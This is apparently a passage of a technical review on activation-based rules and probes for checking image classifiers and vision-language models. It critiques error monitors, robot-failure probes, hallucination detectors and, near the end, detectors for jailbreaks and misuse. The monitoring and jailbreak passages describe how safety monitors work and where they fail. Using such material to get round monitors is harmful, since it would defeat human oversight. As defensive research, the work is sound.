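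Hu and colleagues tested the method by deliberately damaging ResNet18. After they randomised two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. After they randomised the head and left the encoder intact, it attributed 4,571 errors to the head and 101 to the encoder. In this second test, the mapped embedding still led to the correct class for 98% of the misclassified images, so the map preserves class information well. The test did not cover individual concepts.

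The method was much less accurate when the fault was confined to one block of encoder layers. It wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors (72%) to the head.

Hu and colleagues draw semantic heatmaps to see which concepts an error involves. A heatmap is a grid with the 18 concepts along both sides, and each cell stands for one comparison, such as "wheels > ears". For a single image, a cell is 1 if the comparison holds and 0 otherwise. For a group of images, it is the share of images for which the comparison holds. A differential heatmap shows the absolute difference between two groups' heatmaps in each cell.

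Of the 22 truck errors, 8 came from the encoder and 14 from the head. For encoder errors, the shares for ten relevant comparisons differed by 0.25 to 0.45 from those for correctly classified trucks, and most of these comparisons involved wheels or text. For head errors, only two shares differed by more than 0.2. This fits the division into encoder and head errors, because the heatmaps describe the encoder's output. But with only eight encoder errors, each image changes a share by 0.125, so two or three unusual trucks could account for many of the differences.

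For one adversarial attack, the same method attributed 93% of the resulting errors to the encoder. The attack changed each colour value by at most 8/255 and reduced ResNet18's accuracy to zero. Most of the comparisons relevant to trucks changed noticeably, while a few, such as "rectangular > horns", stayed almost the same. Hu and colleagues call the stable comparisons robust and suggest focusing repair on the encoder and the comparisons that changed.

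### Using heatmaps as a run-time monitor

Hu and colleagues also turned the heatmaps into a monitor. For each class, it stores one heatmap for normal images and another for images that an attack made the network assign to that class. A cell in a stored heatmap is 1 if its comparison holds for at least 60% of the images in its group, and 0 otherwise. The monitor compares a new image's heatmap with both stored ones, measuring similarity as the number of cells that are 1 in both heatmaps divided by the number that are 1 in at least one. If the new heatmap is more similar to the attack heatmap, the monitor raises an alarm. The same procedure can detect ordinary misclassifications, using stored heatmaps for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

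| What the monitor looks for | Caught | Normal or correct images passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, limit on each colour value | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB attack | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD attack, limit on total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The low figure for the PGD attack with a limit on total change is mostly harmless, because ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those images correctly. The other attack results are encouraging, but each monitor was trained on examples of the attack it was tested on. The researchers also chose the 60% threshold because it gave the best detection accuracy, which may somewhat inflate the results.

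Hu and colleagues claim a detection accuracy of about 80% for both misclassifications and attacks. The table's overall rate of 16.3% contradicts this. It also conflicts with their results for individual classes, where the monitor caught between 50% and 100% of the errors, because an overall rate cannot be lower than the lowest class rate. The monitor would be poor on either set of figures, since most of its alarms would be false. Given ResNet18's error rate of 3.27%, about one alarm in ten would be correct using the overall figures, and about one in twelve using the average of the class figures.

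Running CLIP alongside the classifier and raising an alarm whenever their labels differ would do far better on this dataset. It would catch at least 145 of the 163 errors and, given CLIP's accuracy of 98.79%, raise only about 40 false alarms on the whole test set. Hu and colleagues reject this option because CLIP takes too much computation at run time, whereas their monitor needs only the map and the stored heatmaps.

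CLIP's weaknesses limit both approaches. The version in the case study classified only 14.8% of images correctly after changes in brightness, so it could not serve as a reference for errors that such changes cause.

### When CLIP is the model under study

Mangal and colleagues also checked CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for RIVAL-10. This needs no map, because CLIP already embeds images and concepts in the same space. For each class, they computed the mean and standard deviation of every embedding value and drew boxes that extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the mean. An image generator given the mean embedding for "car" produced pictures with recognisable features of cars.

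The solver found a counterexample in every case, even in the smallest boxes. For trucks and cars, the largest violation grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest. Mangal and colleagues say this could mean that CLIP has a problem or that the boxes are too permissive. As in the invented case above, a box can include combinations of values that no real image produces.

A successful proof would also mean less for CLIP than for ResNet18, because CLIP's text encoder defines "wheels" and its image encoder supplies the embedding that the solver compares with that definition. If both encoders confused wheels with roads, the proof could still succeed. Activation rules learned from CLIP's own neurons don't need the caption vectors, but their labels must come from somewhere else.

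## Rules extracted from CLIP

Gopinath and colleagues learned rules from CLIP's neurons in a short experiment in their 2025 paper. They labelled each image by whether CLIP had classified it correctly, so the rules are meant to separate CLIP's right answers from its wrong ones. They wrote that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM behavior", but on held-out images the rules did about as well as guessing. The abstract for their April 2026 tool demonstration again mentions the tool's potential for large vision-language models.

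### The images and the activations

The model was CLIP ViT-L/14, whose image encoder is a vision transformer with 24 layers. The encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 square patches and represents each patch with 1,024 numbers. It uses another 1,024 numbers for a summary token, which belongs to no patch and is used to compute the image's embedding. Each layer therefore has 257 positions with 1,024 channels each, or 263,168 activations.

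The experiment used 5,173 photographs of cars and trucks from RIVAL-10. Each RIVAL-10 class combines two ImageNet categories, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), so the photographs covered two kinds of car and two kinds of truck. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 98.12% overall, 98.46% on cars and 97.77% on trucks.

These percentages imply that CLIP misclassified 41 cars and 56 trucks, or 97 images in all. (The paper gives mostly percentages. The reconstructed counts, base rates and estimates below are calculations from its figures, not results that it reports.) Gopinath and colleagues used 97 misclassified images, which must be all of CLIP's errors, and 400 that it classified correctly. They then took three steps:

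1. They ran CLIP on the 497 images and recorded the activations at the eighteenth layer, which took 262 seconds.
2. They labelled each image 1 if CLIP had classified it correctly and 0 if not.
3. They gave the activations and labels to Prophecy, which fitted a decision tree and extracted threshold rules in 81 seconds.

They recorded the activations after the LayerNorm2 step, between the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. This step rescales the 1,024 values at each position to a common average and spread, then multiplies each channel by a learned constant and adds another.

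Prophecy received a table of numbers and did not run CLIP itself. It would have treated numbers from any other model in the same way, which makes it easy to apply to new architectures. But this also means that the 81 seconds measure only how long Prophecy took to fit a decision tree to a wide table. The timing isn't evidence that Prophecy can analyse the computation inside a large transformer.

### Massive activations as the motive

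Gopinath and colleagues say that research on massive activations prompted them to try a vision-language model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines these as activations in a hidden state, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations were massive.

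Sun and colleagues found that setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at one layer cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while fixing them at their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values being present, but not on their changing with the input. They act like a constant bias and draw attention to the tokens where they occur.

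The same study found that massive activations in CLIP ViT-L first appear at the thirteenth layer, with fewer than four per image. They occur in fixed channels, but in different patches from image to image. Setting the two largest to zero significantly lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether a language model produces these values. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) studies a related effect in vision models, where some patch tokens have unusually large values overall. It identifies the neurons that create these tokens and removes the effect by editing those neurons' activations.

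*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that these tokens carry information about background structure and texture in the vision model DINOv2. This need not contradict the finding that massive activations are constant, because only a few of a token's many channels hold massive values.

Massive activations are a weak reason to use Prophecy, because a value that stays almost the same for every image cannot separate correct answers from errors. Their location could still be informative, since a condition on one patch might detect whether a massive activation occurs there. But Gopinath and colleagues do not report which channels hold massive activations or whether any rule uses one.

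We also can't tell from the thresholds whether the rules involve massive activations. In the two main rules, the thresholds range from about −4 to 7, far below 100, but they apply to values that LayerNorm2 has already rescaled. If one value dominates a list of 1,024, LayerNorm2 rescales it to about 32, the square root of 1,023, before applying its learned constants. The tree places each threshold midway between two observed values, so even a threshold of 7 could separate a massive activation from an ordinary one.

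### Two rules for right and wrong answers

The paper lists one rule for each label:

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| CLIP is correct | neuron 139445 > −1.788, neuron 52507 ≤ 3.876, neuron 75351 ≤ 4.957, neuron 88245 > −4.015, neuron 135012 ≤ 6.902, neuron 174394 > −3.071 |
| CLIP is wrong | neuron 139445 ≤ −1.788, neuron 100732 > 0.415, neuron 72927 > −1.138 |

No image can satisfy both rules, because they require neuron 139445 to be on opposite sides of the same threshold.

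The published support and recall figures reveal how many images the researchers used for training. The "correct" rule has a support of 277 and a training recall of 92.33%, which implies 300 correctly classified training images. The "wrong" rule has a support of 21 and a recall of 43.75%, which implies 48 misclassified ones. That leaves 100 correctly classified and 49 misclassified images for the test, and the test percentages fit these numbers exactly:

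| | "Correct" rule | "Wrong" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified training images matched | 277 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Misclassified training images matched | 0 of 48 | 21 of 48 |
| Correctly classified test images matched | 69 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Misclassified test images matched | 34 of 49 | 4 of 49 |
| Test precision | 66.99% | 36.36% |
| Test base rate | 67.11% | 32.89% |

On the test images, the "correct" rule matches 69.0% of CLIP's right answers and 69.4% of its wrong ones. Its precision is therefore almost equal to CLIP's overall accuracy on these images, so the rule doesn't help a user judge whether a given answer is right.

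The "wrong" rule is slightly above its base rate, but this is based on very few images. It matches eleven test images, four of which are errors. Eleven images chosen at random would contain between three and four errors on average.

The test included only 49 errors, so a weak signal could have gone unnoticed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the "correct" rule's two match rates runs from about −16 to +15 percentage points. On the training images, the difference was 92 points.

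The paper's summary score, which averages each rule's F1 on training and test images, makes the rules look better than this. The "correct" rule averages 82.00, from 96.01 on training images and 67.98 on test images. A rule with no conditions, which labels every image "correct", would average 86.5, from 92.6 on training images and 80.3 on test images.

### The same rules at CLIP's real error rate

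Errors make up a third of the test images but less than 2% of the full set of 5,173 car and truck photographs. If the "wrong" rule matched errors and correct answers in the full set at the same rates as in the test, it would flag about 8 of the 97 errors and about 355 of the 5,076 correct answers. About 2% of the flagged images would be errors, compared with 1.9% if images were flagged at random.

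The "correct" rule would have a precision of 98.1% on the full set, which is the same as CLIP's own accuracy. The unusually high share of errors in the test makes it easier to see that the rule is uninformative.

### Separating cars from trucks

In an appendix, Gopinath and colleagues try to improve the rules by giving cars and trucks separate labels. This produces four groups: misclassified cars, correctly classified cars, correctly classified trucks and misclassified trucks. The reconstructed test set contains 21, 50, 50 and 28 of these respectively. One rule for each group gave the following results:

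| Group | Training images matched | Test images matched | Of these, in the right group | Test precision | Group's share of all test images | Group's share of test images of that vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, misclassified | 5 | 5 | 1 | 20.00% | 14.1% | 29.6% |
| Cars, correct | 114 | 44 | 26 | 59.09% | 33.6% | 70.4% |
| Trucks, correct | 117 | 46 | 27 | 58.70% | 33.6% | 64.1% |
| Trucks, misclassified | 10 | 7 | 3 | 42.86% | 18.8% | 35.9% |

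The rules for correct answers score well above the base rates for all test images, so they contain information. But the label now depends on both which vehicle the picture shows and whether CLIP classified it correctly, and a rule can beat the base rate by distinguishing only the vehicle.

The last column gives the precision of a hypothetical rule that identifies the vehicle perfectly but can't distinguish CLIP's correct classifications from its errors. Its precision would be 70.4% for correctly classified cars and 64.1% for correctly classified trucks, and both learned rules are less precise.

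CLIP's own answer also does better than the learned rules, and unlike the previous comparison, using it doesn't require knowing the true class, which a monitor would not have. At most 78 test images can have the answer "car" (the 50 correctly classified cars and the 28 misclassified trucks), so treating every such image as a correctly classified car would give a precision of at least 64.1%. The same approach gives at least 70.4% for trucks. It would also find every correctly classified image, whereas the learned rules find 52% of the cars and 54% of the trucks.

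The conditions are consistent with the rules mainly recognising vehicles. Both rules for cars require neuron 396 to be at most −2.909, and both rules for trucks require it to be above that value. The tree separates right answers from wrong ones only in later conditions, using neuron 33 for trucks and neuron 203801 for cars.

Little evidence supports those later conditions. The rule for misclassified cars matches five training images, and only one of the five test images it matches belongs to the group. For the misclassified truck rule, three of the seven matching test images belong to the group, but seven truck images chosen at random would include two or three.

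### Why the rules fit the training images so well

The tree was trained on only 348 images and had 263,168 activations to choose from, or about 750 per image. By comparison, the on/off rule for the digit 2 in the first section came from a layer of 32 neurons and tens of thousands of images. A tree with few samples and many features is "very likely to overfit", according to the *Decision Trees* page of the manual for scikit-learn, the library that Prophecy uses. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data.

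With 348 images, each neuron has up to 347 possible thresholds, so the tree's first split alone has about 91 million candidates. The program keeps the one that best separates the labels, even if it does so only by chance.

A calculation shows how far luck can go. Suppose that no neuron carries any information about CLIP's errors, and line up the 348 training images by one neuron's value. The chance that the five images with the lowest values are all errors is

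> (48/348) × (47/347) × (46/346) × (45/345) × (44/344) ≈ 0.00004

This probability is tiny for one neuron, but there are 263,168 neurons, and the five errors could be at either end of the line, so about 22 neurons should pass this test by luck. About three should have six errors in a row at one end. Each of these neurons would give a rule with one condition and a training precision of 100%, and none of the rules would work on new images.

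The "correct" rule has the form one would expect from such accidents. Its six conditions exclude all 48 misclassified training images but only 23 of the 300 correctly classified ones. The condition on neuron 139445 excludes at least the 21 errors that match the "wrong" rule. That left at most 27 errors for the other five conditions, or about five each, and each condition excluded its share by ruling out high or low values of one neuron.

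CLIP's eighteenth layer may still contain information about errors. A useful neuron may be among the 263,168, but with so few images the tree can't reliably distinguish it from neurons that seem to predict errors only by chance.

Only 14% of the training images were misclassified, which made this harder. scikit-learn's documentation recommends balancing the classes before fitting a tree. Prophecy has an option for this, but the command printed for the CLIP experiment doesn't use it. Pinconschi and colleagues had found that balancing greatly improved Prophecy as a monitor on CIFAR-10, although that network made far more errors for Prophecy to learn from.

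### Where the neurons probably are

Gopinath and colleagues identify each neuron only by its place in the list of 263,168 and do not explain how they ordered the list. The most natural order puts the 1,024 channels of the summary token first, followed by those of each patch in turn. The locations below are inferred by assuming this order.

Neuron 33 and neuron 396, which separates cars from trucks, would then both be in the summary token. CLIP computes its image embedding from that token, so information about the vehicle should collect there. This placement supports the assumed order, since the summary token holds only one in 257 of the activations.

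Neuron 139445 would be in a single patch. Dividing 139,445 by 1,024 gives 136 with a remainder of 181, so it would be channel 181 at position 136. With the summary token at position 0, position 136 is one of the four patches in the middle of the picture. Neuron 88245, which also appears in the "correct" rule, would be the same channel in a patch further up and to the left.

The eight neurons in the two main rules would all be in different patches, with none in the summary token, and would belong to seven different channels. Massive activations occur in only a few fixed channels, so most of the rules' conditions are probably unrelated to massive activations.

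A condition on one patch is also an odd way to detect an error. Moving the vehicle slightly could change which part of it the patch covers, and therefore whether the image satisfies the rule, even though attention lets the patch's values reflect the rest of the image. Shifting each image a few pixels and checking whether it still satisfies the rule would test this.

### Proof, repair and monitoring

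Gopinath and colleagues did not try to prove any CLIP rules or use them for repair or monitoring, which they leave to future work. The results suggest that each of these applications would need better rules first.

A solver cannot check the two main rules, because they are about whether CLIP's predictions are correct. It could in principle check rules about what CLIP predicts, such as "the closest caption is a truck", but the researchers did not extract any.

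A repair in the style of NNrepair would change weights until CLIP's misclassified images matched the "correct" rule. But 34 of the 49 misclassified test images already match it, with every neuron in the rule in the right range, so the method would have nothing to change for them.

Used as a monitor, the two rules would have flagged 4 of the 49 test errors and passed 34 as correct. The other 11 match neither rule. A full monitor could also use the tree's remaining leaves, but the paper gives no test results for them.

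### What a fair test would need

A rule that detects CLIP's errors is useful only if it adds something to CLIP's own confidence. The usual measure is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, use as their main baseline. CLIP first computes the similarity sⱼ between the image and each caption j, then turns the similarities into probabilities:

> pⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

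where τ is a constant learned in training. The uncertainty is 1 minus the largest probability. As an invented example, let τ be 0.01 and let the captions for "car" and "truck" have similarities of 0.25 and 0.22. The probability of "car" is then 95%, so the uncertainty is 5%. If the similarity for "truck" rises to 0.245, the uncertainty rises to 38%, and a monitor could ask a person to check the image.

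A known weakness of MCM is that models like CLIP tend to give high confidence to some of their errors, as Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) note in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*. But Lafon and colleagues found that MCM is hard to beat even with leading methods, and they call it a strong baseline when the model's accuracy is high, as it is on these cars and trucks. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) lists other simple scores that could serve as baselines, such as the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when CLIP spreads them over many captions.

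The test should also use a realistic mix of right and wrong answers, or at least convert its results to CLIP's real error rate. Lafon and colleagues evaluate their error detector on 16 datasets, which include ordinary objects, closely related categories and image captions. Datasets on which CLIP makes more mistakes would supply more errors to learn from. The experiment already includes all of CLIP's errors on RIVAL-10's cars and trucks, so adding more images from these classes that CLIP classifies correctly would not help much.

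Lin and colleagues report good error detection on five datasets with as few as 10 training images per class, so a small training set does not by itself rule it out. They project the image features and describe each class with a multivariate Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution over several values) instead of searching for individual neurons. This leaves much less room for chance matches than choosing freely among 263,168 activations.

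Prophecy could also limit its choices. scikit-learn's documentation recommends reducing the number of features before fitting a tree, and suggests starting with a minimum of five training images per leaf. Using only the summary token would leave 1,024 activations, about three per training image. This would reduce the number of neurons expected to have five errors in a row by luck, as calculated above, from 22 to less than 0.1.

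Researchers could measure how much chance still contributes to the rules' results by shuffling the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the training images and learning the rules again. The shuffled labels have no connection to the images, so any rule learned from them fits by chance. If the real rules do no better than the shuffled ones on held-out images, they contain no detectable information. Repeating the experiment with different training and test images would show whether the same neurons keep appearing in the rules, which matters because small changes in the data can produce a completely different decision tree.

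A rule could pass these tests just by recognising one kind of vehicle. If CLIP confuses one of the two kinds of truck with cars much more often than the other, a rule that recognises that kind of truck would seem to predict errors without detecting anything unusual in how CLIP processed a particular image. Comparing right and wrong answers within each of the four ImageNet categories would show whether a rule does this.

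## Activation-based checks on generative and robot-controlling models

CLIP only matches images with captions, but many newer VLMs write text and some control robots. A generative VLM usually consists of an image encoder, often CLIP's, and a language model. A small layer between them converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every layer of the language model computes a list of activations for each image vector and each token of the question and the answer so far.

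Several research groups have used these activations to predict errors or spot dangerous requests. Most train linear probes or small neural networks instead of learning activation rules.

### Linear probes and activation rules

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

> w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > t

In the small network from the first section, the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both switch on neurons A and B, so no on/off rule at layer one can separate them. The probe 0.5·A − 0.2·B > 0 can, because the sum is 0.3 for the first input and −0.9 for the second. The probe is also right for every other input, because neuron C receives this same sum and the network predicts class 1 exactly when C is on.

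The outcome depends on how large A is relative to B, and a rule that tests one neuron at a time can only approximate that. For example, the threshold rule "A is on and B is at most 4" also separates the two inputs, but it is wrong for (2, 1), where A is 1, B is 3 and the scores tie.

Probes are harder to read than rules. A rule with six conditions fits on one line, even if nobody knows what the neurons stand for, whereas a probe on a large model has thousands of weights. A solver can represent either easily, because a probe is a single linear inequality. However, an on/off rule leaves the solver fewer cases to check, because it fixes the state of each neuron it mentions. A probe usually fixes none, because a high value of one neuron can offset a low value of another.

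### Warnings before a robot fails

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested probes on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it on five simulated manipulation tasks, with 20 trials per task, and recorded one activation vector from a chosen layer at each step. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with normal images, but in only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

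The researchers wanted a score that rises shortly before a failure. They counted a step as positive if it came within 15 steps before the logged failure, and compared three scores:

- **Mean difference:** how far the activations point from the average for successful episodes towards the average for failed ones.
- **Logistic probe:** a linear probe trained to recognise the steps just before a failure.
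- **Action disagreement:** how much the chosen movement varies when the image changes slightly. This baseline uses no activations.

They measured each score in two ways. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive step scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is the average precision as the threshold is lowered and recall rises from 0 to 1. For guessing, it equals the base rate. These are the results on failed episodes with the black rectangle:

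| Layer | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, logistic probe | AUPRC, mean difference | AUPRC, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.666 | 0.952 | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.585 | 0.801 | 0.035 | 0.092 |
| 16 | 0.654 | 0.972 | 0.057 | 0.352 |

Action disagreement had an AUROC of 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

The probe at layer 16 has an almost perfect AUROC but a much lower AUPRC, because positive steps are rare. At most 16 steps per failed episode are positive, and the paper's warning figures imply that episodes last several hundred steps, so the base rate is probably 3% or 4%. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 steps are positive and that a monitor catches 270 of them while flagging 5% of the others. It then raises 485 false alarms, so only 36% of its alarms are correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it measures how often a positive step scores higher than a negative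 one, which doesn't depend on how rare positive steps are.

Mahato and Ren also counted warnings on normal images. They set the threshold so that 5% of steps exceeded it, and started a warning after two such steps in a row. The layer 16 probe gave 3.32 warnings per episode. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA also fails often on normal images, but an operator would still be interrupted several times in a typical episode.

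To test whether the probe had only learned to detect the black rectangle, the researchers applied it without retraining to episodes with a shaking camera. Its AUROC fell to 0.689 and its AUPRC to 0.062. The trained probe lost most of its advantage over the mean difference, which fell only from 0.654 to 0.635. A third test, with shifted colours, was uninformative because OpenVLA did not fail in any of the 100 episodes.

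Even the result of 0.972 does not show that the probe can predict failures in new episodes. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have matched test situations to ones from training. It could also be tracking time, because the software logged a failure at the time limit when it detected no specific mistake. A simple step counter, which the study did not include as a baseline, could predict those failures. Mahato and Ren say that the probe may be detecting task progress and call for tests with new starting positions and seeds. They name SAFE, a 2025 detector tested on unseen tasks, as the closest earlier work.

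### What individual neurons respond to

Activation rules for a generative VLM would be easier to judge if engineers knew what its neurons respond to. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Xu, Lan and colleagues studied this in LLaVA 1.5, whose language model has 352,256 feed-forward neurons (11,008 in each of 32 layers). For each neuron, they found the 50 of 23,000 image-text pairs that activated it most strongly and checked whether the high activations fell on image tokens, text tokens or both.

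About 5.4% of neurons responded almost only to images, 14.2% almost only to text and 5.5% to both. A neuron was counted in one of these groups if at least 80% or so of its top examples fit that group. Another 5.7% responded clearly to neither, and the remaining 69% had mixed behaviour. Neurons specific to images or text were most common in the early and middle layers, and those that responded to both in the late layers. For example, one neuron responded to aeroplanes and airports in both pictures and words.

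The researchers asked GPT-4o to describe what each neuron responds to, then tested each description by using it to predict that neuron's activations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none, the descriptions scored 0.16 for image neurons, 0.24 for text neurons and 0.235 for neurons that responded to both. Descriptions based on randomly chosen examples scored almost as high for image neurons, at 0.14. So replacing "neuron 1410 is above 3" with "the image shows an aeroplane" would usually misstate what the rule checks.

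Neurons without a clear role also contribute to the model's accuracy. Removing the 14.6% of neurons most likely to respond to neither images nor text lowered accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

### Predicting hallucinations

A VLM hallucinates when its answer contradicts the image, for example by mentioning an object that isn't there. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations before the model had written any tokens. They gave eight VLMs 10,000 questions about images and used GPT-4 to judge which answers contained hallucinations. Its judgments matched human experts' on 97% of a sample of 200.

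The probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers, trained on activations from the image encoder, the last image token in the language model and the last token of the question. The last question token worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.873 at the final layer, compared with 0.694 for the image encoder and 0.685 for the last image token. The best layer varied by model. In Gemma 3, the score rose from 0.717 at the first layer to 0.935 at the last, while Molmo did best halfway through. FastVLM was an exception, with only 0.614 at the last question token.

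The probes' average AUROC of 0.873 may partly reflect their ability to recognise difficult kinds of question. Hallucination rates ranged from 6% for the easiest domain to 47% for questions about time and video, so a probe could score well overall just by telling the domains apart. Within each of the eight domains, the average AUROC was lower than 0.873, and for time and video it was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. Kogilathota and colleagues also split the questions at random, so the probes were trained on questions from all six source datasets, and their performance on a new dataset is unknown.

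Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found an even simpler shortcut in detectors that check each object as the model writes a caption. VLMs hallucinate more towards the end of a caption, perhaps because they rely increasingly on what they have already written. The researchers therefore tested a baseline that uses only an object's position in the caption, divided by the caption's length, and ignores the image and the model's activations. Averaged over six VLMs, it had an AUROC of 0.805 and an AUPRC of 0.490. The best of seven published detectors, which adds up the attention from a word to the image, scored 0.813 and 0.504.

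Two further tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B suggest that some detectors mostly measure position:

- **A blank image.** The researchers kept the original caption but replaced the image with plain grey. The two detectors based on attention performed almost as well as before, so they could hardly have been checking the caption against the picture.
- **Small objects first.** They asked the model to describe the least obvious objects first, which moved hallucinations towards the start of the caption. The same two detectors then did little better than guessing.

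Other detectors did respond to the image. Combining all seven with the position baseline raised AUPRC from 0.51 to 0.71, so activations can add information beyond position. But a decision tree trained on hallucination labels could easily pick neurons that track position, so its rules would need to pass both of these tests. *HaloProbe* (2026) handles this by giving its detector each object word's position and repetition count as separate inputs, alongside attention and confidence.

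The choice of tokens also matters for longer answers. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes probes on Qwen3-VL that mark which words of an answer are hallucinated. The probes improved greatly when their input included a compressed version of the image-token activations as well as the answer-token activations.

A small experiment shows that a model's activations can contain information that its answer does not reflect. In an informal post, *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, the author showed LLaVA-1.5-7B 39 images without a lamp and asked whether each contained one. The model answered yes every time. The author then converted the activations at the image tokens into scores for all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16, while the absent lamp ranked 111th. When asked to choose between the lamp and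 an object in the picture, the model was right in at least 75 of 78 trials. A monitor could in principle catch such errors, although this test covered only 13 kinds of object.

### Detecting unsafe requests

Developers train VLMs to refuse dangerous requests, but some inputs, known as jailbreaks, cause the models to comply anyway. Like monitors for image classifiers, jailbreak detectors can be trained on past failures or designed to flag anything unfamiliar.

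*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes the second approach. Its detector learns to reconstruct activation-based features of safe inputs and flags any input that it reconstructs badly. The paper argues that a detector trained on particular attacks may not recognise new ones. *HiddenDetect* (2025) compares the activations at each layer with a vector that represents refusal, and needs no trained classifier.

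*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) provides evidence for training detectors on both safe inputs and known attacks, where these are available. Adding malicious examples to an existing detector that modelled only one kind of input raised its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. A new detector based on the VLM's activations reached 0.986 on LLaVA. Again, though, AUROC does not show how many of the alarms would be false.

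### Explicit rules for language models

The closest counterpart to activation rules in large models is *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), a system for text. It lets people write rules in terms of 23 concepts, such as "the model is making a threat" or "the topic is taxation". The rule for detecting tax scams, for example, requires both of these concepts. Other rules also use "or", and the language allows "not".

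GAVEL works in three steps:

1. For each concept, GPT-4.1 writes a few hundred example sentences. The monitored language model rewrites them while thinking about the concept, and the system records its activations.
2. A small recurrent network learns to recognise the concepts from these activations.
3. During a conversation, the network reports which concepts are present at each token, and the system checks the rules.

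The rules are much easier to read than conditions on numbered neurons, and an engineer can change them without retraining the detector. But each concept depends on a neural network that is hard to interpret. A person can see that a warning was due to "threat" and "taxation" but not why the network detected a threat.

The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, with harmless conversations on similar subjects for comparison. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed, averaged 0.96 for the rules and 0.92 for a classifier trained directly on activations from each kind of misuse. The rules flagged almost none of the harmless conversations, while the classifier flagged 7%.

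GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and these test conversations, which may have made the conversations easier to classify. Rozenfeld and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 8.8% and 0.8% on conversations from two existing datasets. Once a concept is marked as present, it stays marked for the rest of the conversation, which is one likely reason for the higher rate. A user who asks for a story with a threatening villain and later for help with a tax return could therefore trigger the tax-scam rule.

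The rules detected four kinds of misuse about as often in Spanish and Mandarin as in English, although the training sentences were all in English. An automated version of the method generated concepts and rules for existing safety benchmarks and caught 97% of cases in one of them. The experiments covered only text, so it is unknown whether the method would work for images.

### Editing neurons to correct a VLM

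NNrepair used activation rules as repair targets in small classifiers, but no published work appears to do this in a generative VLM. Researchers have instead edited neurons that seem responsible for a particular answer. *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual aim as correcting errors without changing unrelated behaviour.

*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) describes DECODE, which looks for the neurons that contribute most to a fact when a model reads text and when it sees an image. One edit was meant to teach a model that the common yellowthroat, a bird, is a New World warbler. The neuron that DECODE selected for text mainly responded to words beginning with "war", such as "ward". When the selected neuron responded to something other than the fact, as it did here, the correction often failed once the question was reworded, though it left unrelated answers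 largely unchanged.

*Lost in Read-out* (2026) changes a single neuron in the last layer of Qwen3.5 models to improve their ratings of image quality. The edited neuron adds a chosen weighted sum of activations to the score, so the edit in effect builds a linear probe into the network. In the smallest model, it changes only 2,048 weights. An edit fitted to one wording of the question scored 0.83 with that wording but 0.72 on average with twelve others. An edit fitted to several wordings scored 0.80 in both cases.

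The edited neuron is active for almost every input, so it can also affect text unrelated to images. To address this, the paper chooses the weights so that the sum is zero for activations recorded from text alone. This protects the model's text-only ability, at least on inputs like the recorded ones, but does not guarantee that its other answers about images stay the same.

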